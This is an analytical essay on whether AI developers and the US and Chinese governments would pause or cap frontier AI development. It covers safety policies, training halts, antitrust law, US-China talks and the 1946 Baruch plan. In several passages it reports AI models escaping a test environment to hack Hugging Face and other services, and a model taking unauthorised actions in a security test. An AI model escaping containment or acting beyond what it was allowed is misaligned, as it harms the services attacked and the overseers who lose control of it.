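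In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards that later models would need. The post cites a RAND study which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

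Keeping the promise had not been expensive for Anthropic until then. It introduced the safeguards for its third risk level in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels that needed more expensive safeguards, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse the change and judged that developers' safety frameworks in general "have weak teeth".

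### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
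- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay development until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that AI-driven research has doubled the pace of progress. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to any delay for less capable models, or in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worries critics most. In stag hunt terms, Anthropic promises to hold back if it is far ahead or if everyone else holds back.

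In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Because this wording only describes an attitude, no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken it.

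Version 3.0 did add two requirements that apply if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose the risk anyway. Anthropic must explain this reasoning in a published report, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve.

### Clauses on rivals at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar exception, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards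 more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google may consider what other public models can do as part of its ordinary risk assessment before releasing a model. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, releasing its own adds little risk. Google also writes that its precautions would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations took similar ones.

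Google's framework places few restrictions on training. Google must have safeguards against misuse before releasing a model to outsiders, but not before developing it further. It must adequately protect the weights before continuing development, though it can meet this requirement by matching the security of comparable models.

All three companies therefore let a careless competitor lower the standard they hold themselves to. A single developer outside an agreement could loosen the rules for the rest, even if none of them wanted that.

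### Models that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. One of the company's product managers told Axios that Anthropic had been "deliberately more conservative" with that release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

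Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales, which is evidence that it will accept a commercial cost for safety. The delay is weak evidence that it would pause development, because selected customers had the model throughout and nothing obliged Anthropic to stop work on the next one.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model went further. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest category in its framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI kept that promise even though it had become expensive, and did not use its clause on rivals to avoid it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.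 The post also set out the safeguards for releasing the model. By December an Astra model was on sale and among the strongest available to the public.

### The training halts of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI models escaped their controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

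OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold then, but smaller training runs and product work continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. The new controls include ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

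Two weeks later Anthropic revealed its own halt. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

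Both companies stopped without an agreement that the other would, while both were reportedly preparing to go public. This contradicts the claim that a leading developer never halts training while rivals continue. But each stopped to deal with a failure of its own systems, much as an airline grounds its planes after an accident, and not because AI in general was advancing too fast.

Each company also decided for itself what to stop and for how long. Rivals learned most of the details afterwards, so they could not have matched a halt as it happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

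### A six-week delay and what it buys

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. No incident had prompted the delay, which lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

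Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which models how AI progress might accelerate as AI systems take over more of AI research. For this estimate, the group modeled a delay in the training run while research and development continued.

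That assumption explains most of the result. During the six weeks, researchers and their existing models still run experiments and find better training methods. The delayed run can then use those methods, which makes up for most of the lost time. On these figures, each week of waiting delays dangerous AI by only 8 to 12 hours. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate measures only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. It leaves out what Anthropic achieves during the wait, which was the company's stated reason for waiting. If six weeks of engineering closed a serious security hole, the delay would be worth more than the estimated two or three days.

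Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. This restriction is smaller than the pretraining delay but might have a larger effect, because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself.

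A short voluntary wait would slow AI development only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an existing forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait before using a new AI model would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the best model they already had, which would be only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

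Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). One morning's price proves little, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any developer that slows down. Investors may also have expected the delay to cost Anthropic little.

### What developers ask for instead

Developers have increasingly asked for a slowdown that would apply to their competitors too. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the report called on the world's major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

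In July employees of several frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools for use later, if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Nolan reports that their companies endorsed the letter within hours.

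In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that a pause would have been pointless in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thought this had changed. AI was now speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

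He proposed three steps:

- Each developer would admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever others did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side could verify it.

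*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed the call by the end of that weekend. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down.

In the November essay, Amodei turned part of this into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

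Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disagrees about pausing. The project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. It proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

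Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. The two companies agree on having a limit but disagree about what it should measure, and an international body would face the same problem.

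### Why they cannot simply agree among themselves

Several chief executives say they would slow down if the others did. They cannot just agree to do so, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output. The penalties include fines, prison for executives, and lawsuits in which customers can recover three times their losses.

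A joint promise not to train larger models could look like an agreement to restrict output, or at least to stop competing on quality. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. An agreement to slow research can lead to a government lawsuit even if it never mentions prices.

Good intentions are a poor defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition is itself dangerous, because Congress has decided in favour of competition and only Congress can make an exception.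 Developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

Antitrust law allows any company to pause alone. Companies may lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrain them all, so the employees' letter and Amodei's essays raise no antitrust problem. Companies may also develop common tests and safety standards, if these are not a cover for restricting competition. A company can publish a conditional policy like Anthropic's appendix, though regulators have sometimes treated a detailed public offer to rivals as an invitation to collude.

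Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, though it is unclear whether a pause would fit the Act's purposes. The simplest solution is for the government to impose a limit by law, since a company that obeys a law has made no agreement with its rivals. For antitrust purposes, a treaty backed by domestic legislation is therefore safer than a private pact.

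### Do these calls serve the companies that make them?

Critics suspect that developers ask for regulation because it would protect them from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about an earlier Amodei essay, compares his proposals to an approval process designed by a drug company and too expensive for any maker of generic drugs to complete. Mandatory testing, with government power to block models that fail, would be hardest on developers who give their model weights away, because they earn less from each model and cannot control it after release.

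The timing of Anthropic's June report has also aroused suspicion. Fudan University points out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days earlier. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's strong concern about the dangers was not enough to make him delay the sale.

The charge is plausible for costly testing rules, which large companies can afford more easily. It is less plausible for a waiting period or a cap on training, because these restrict whoever is ahead, and a newcomer without a frontier model gives up nothing. Anthropic's policy also says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But a limit on the whole frontier could keep developers in their current order, which would benefit the leader.

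In his defence, Amodei argues that a successful developer can raise standards elsewhere. He writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, other companies take more interest in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect on recruitment is real but considers the standards at the top still far too low to justify speeding up the race.

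Karpf concludes that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is an argument for public oversight of AI companies, so a reader who entirely distrusts Amodei's motives could still want much of what he proposes.

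### How far is the objection true?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training in 2026 while rivals went on, and at least one of these delays did not follow an accident. The claim that leading developers "would not pause unilaterally" is therefore wrong if it means that none will stop while rivals continue. The two companies' conduct also shows that a developer can suspend its largest training runs within days, keep selling its existing products and start the runs again later.

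The objection is right about longer pauses. None of the halts with a published length lasted much more than six weeks, most research continued throughout, and there is no sign that any developer gave up its position in the race. Amodei thinks an extra year would greatly reduce the danger, but that is almost nine times as long as his company's planned delay. Anthropic has also written that it cannot commit to its full safety recommendations unless others follow them.

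The evidence comes mainly from two companies. Anthropic disclosed its halt in September and was, by Nolan's count, only the second of the leading laboratories to do so. Google, Meta and xAI might behave differently, and Chinese developers face different pressures. A developer that never pauses affects the others more than one that sometimes does, because the others' policies allow them to relax in response.

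## Would Washington and Beijing accept limits?

Developers that want a slowdown mostly want governments to impose it on everyone. In practice, that depends on the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Neither country has agreed to limit how capable those models may become.

### The case for not binding the leader

McBride and Thierer oppose AI treaties mainly on strategic grounds. In January 2025 they argued that the American lead in AI is essential to national security, and that other countries would use any binding agreement to catch up or move ahead. They expect authoritarian governments to ignore such agreements, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They note that China had declined to sign even a non-binding document on the military use of AI.

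McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could detect violations. Nuclear treaties have a clear aim and often cover components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. With AI, a government would probably need deep access to a rival's models, data and code to check compliance. McBride and Thierer think states are highly unlikely to grant this, since companies had refused early access even to the first AI safety institutes. They favor talks but think binding limits would be foolish.

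Their point about companies has weakened since then. Anthropic and OpenAI now admit outside evaluators, and the NSA examines unreleased models. But these arrangements don't give a rival government access, and in June Washington barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The argument is also weaker against a cap on compute, which would not require access to the weights. The essay asserts that states cheat but gives no examples.

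Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has represented the United States in AI talks with China, made the argument more briefly on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The quotation appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants the two governments to discuss slowing down.

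Bessent's reason counts against the US stopping alone, but not against it stopping together with China. The think tank says Chinese cooperation might change the administration's mind, or the administration might continue anyway. Bessent's other remarks suggest that he cares about staying ahead for its own sake. In May he said he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were leading (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

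### What the US government has done

At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected international governance of AI. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language report *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation. The second version would leave room for strong American rules, but both would exclude an international body that limits AI production.

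The US government has intervened at home more than these speeches suggest. The Center for American Progress describes what amounts to a secret licensing system. It grew out of an executive order of 2 June, which called for a "voluntary framework" that the administration had still not published by September. The government imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models and also got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework exempts Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The administration had considered acting against those models, but American technology companies objected.

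On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have hired auditors before there is a common standard for them to apply.

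The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Its known commitments concern how companies manage risk, and none limits the size of a training run.

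### The hotline and the 2026 summits

Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two results on AI: a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, which IANS quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two steps in almost the same words.

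If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call over the channel might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But the Chinese text does not define an incident or require either government to report one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

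In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human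 control. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit what either country builds.

None of these arrangements legally requires either country to limit AI production. The measures that are legally binding serve other purposes. US export controls restrict which chips China can buy. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

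### What Beijing says it wants

China supports international governance of AI more openly than the United States does, and has started its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation body in July 2025, and Xi spoke at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026. The Center for American Progress describes the organisation as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference that July.

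In his launch speech, Xi asked for openness and for AI that is "always under human control". Listeners widely took openness to mean models that anyone can download. The two aims conflict once a model becomes dangerous, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Some experts took the speech as a hint that China might restrict its own open models.

Chinese officials have since said more about risk. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly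 improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but the journal probably wouldn't have published such a warning if the leadership considered the idea foolish.

Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television set out two principles that many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the second was that Washington should show that its rules also bind American companies, by investigating them, publishing the rules and requiring outside audits. The Center for American Progress, which quotes a translation, argues that the United States has already met much of the second condition.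 It also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That proposal is closer to a limit on AI than anything the US government has offered in public.

The Communist Party has a selfish reason to be serious about this, because an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders trust their control over their own companies and worry more about an American developer rushing out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing has a strong motive to want limits on American developers but a weaker one to accept limits itself.

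### Are the talks a way to catch up?

Some critics suspect that China discusses safety in order to narrow the American lead. McBride and Thierer predict that rivals would exploit American restraint. The first Chinese principle could help China do this, because if Washington agreed to separate security from competition, Beijing could argue that the chip controls are a matter of competition and should end.

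According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators said, by contrast, that Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They also expected further American controls, which they thought would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

So far the talks have not brought China any visible relief on chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Beijing still went ahead with the meeting, which suggests that it wants the talks for other reasons. The evidence is weak, though, because China gives up very little by talking.

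Chinese developers also have ways to catch up without a treaty. In September, US security agencies accused six of them of large-scale distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

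Some limits would favour China more than others. Under a common cap, a Chinese developer below the cap could keep advancing until it reached the American level. If both countries instead stopped training new frontier models on the same day, the American lead would last as long as the halt did. The United States might therefore find a mutual pause easier to accept than a permanent common cap, and China might prefer the cap.

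### How much is the lead worth?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour an international halt, estimate that the United States could pause for about six months before a Chinese developer caught up. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

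The American advantage in chips appears to be larger. Bessent told CNBC in November that the most advanced American AI chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which he called second-tier. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". Bessent has a political interest in saying the export controls work. But if he is right, an American developer that resumed training after a pause would still have better hardware than its Chinese rivals.

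Catching up is also easier than overtaking. If American companies stopped training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese developers could go on learning from those models and might draw level in the estimated six months. After that, they would have no stronger American model to copy and might need much longer to build a lead.

A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal. As AI takes over more of AI research, each month may bring more progress than the last, so the same lead would mean a larger gap in capability. Bessent also argues that American developers need their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. However, a lead does not protect a country from its own systems, and the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were American.

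The United States could also use its six-month lead to proceed more cautiously for a time, but that is shorter than the delays that Amodei and the AI Futures Project think would greatly reduce the danger. Critics of a pause can fairly say that the United States would soon lose its lead if it stopped alone. Supporters of a treaty can use the same figure to argue that the United States cannot make AI safe enough without Chinese cooperation.

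Another argument for negotiating now is that the United States can spread its own rules more easily while it is ahead. Bessent said in May that the country would put its own best practices and values into its AI rules and then "roll those out to the world". If the gap closes, China will have less reason to accept American terms, so a government that refuses limits to protect its lead may have to negotiate later, after losing it.

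### Pressure at home

Most Americans would like AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

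Neither result shows that voters want an international inspectorate, or would accept one if it meant a Chinese lead. Local votes are also hard to interpret. On 3 November voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures, but opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Limits on construction could slow AI development whatever the reason for them.

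Democrats won both houses of Congress that day and take control in January. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided many races but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress could require reports on data centres or give an agency power over training runs. Trump could veto such a law, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. Congress also cannot negotiate with Beijing, so a treaty with China would have to wait for a President who wanted one.

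The money invested in AI makes limits harder for Washington to accept. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory might slow data centre construction. A cap on training would threaten some of the same spending, although companies could still use most of their chips to serve customers. Any administration would hesitate to risk a larger fall, and this one has presented American dominance in AI as an economic achievement.

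China's leaders do not face contested elections, but they also want AI for economic growth. At the APEC summit, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to adopt AI more widely. A limit on frontier training would be easier for him to accept if it did not restrict that wider use.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have not finished their tariff deal, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip controls and the change of power in Congress to strain relations further.

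## What does the history of nuclear control show?

The United States has considered giving up a technological lead before. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed that an international authority take over the production of atomic energy and eventually the bombs themselves. The plan failed within a year. Governments later settled for the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

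### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, chaired its consultants. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the most detailed American plan of the period. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

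The consultants thought that inspections alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the plan, a UN Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and carry out every activity with a military use, including weapons research. States could run power stations, but the authority would supply the fuel and inspect them. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the treaty whatever their reason, so inspectors would not have to guess at intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

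The plan relied on uranium being indispensable for a bomb. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, that control would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They were right about uranium, but they also expected the authority to "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is impossible.

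An equivalent body for AI would own the chip factories and the largest data centres, train the most capable models itself and supply countries with less dangerous ones. Guterres and the 20 countries that called for a new institution in September 2026 asked for far less.

### The veto and the order of steps

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had changed the consultants' plan so that private companies would do the mining and refining. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment.

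Negotiators spent much of the talks arguing over the veto, although it probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway. The other powers could then go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

The order of steps was a more serious problem. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end and could keep making them for most of the time until then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could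 leave after the early stages having given up very little.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

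In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. By then both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain of this. Stalin also expected the United States to keep its own weapons whatever it promised.

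The Soviet government had good reasons to fear inspections. Several American generals favoured destroying its atomic programme before it produced a bomb, but their planners struggled to choose targets because they did not know where the plants were, which international inspectors would have found out. Foreign visitors might also have weakened the government's hold over a closed society. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation thought any controlling organisation would "in reality, probably" be American.

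Support in Washington was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe and believed they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

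Two of the government's senior science advisers warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was much more accurate than Groves's, even though he knew more about the American project than almost anyone. Bessent's remark that China is probably many years behind in AI chips therefore deserves some caution.

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That is part of the explanation, but Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests that security mattered more. They doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They also think better-informed officials and a clearer process would probably not have produced an agreement.

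However, they suggest that a deal might have been easier if the two powers had been equally strong, because each could then have given up the same things. The United States and China are closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946, since both already build advanced models. But an AI agreement is harder in another way, because the worst risks from AI are still predictions, whereas the world had already seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima.

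Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from one failed negotiation, though they also find some encouragement in it. A government seriously considered giving up its monopoly on nuclear weapons, and a plan that would normally have sounded naive became official policy. The shock of the new weapon and the recent memory of a terrible war made this possible, but much of the support soon disappeared.

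### The weaker bargain that followed

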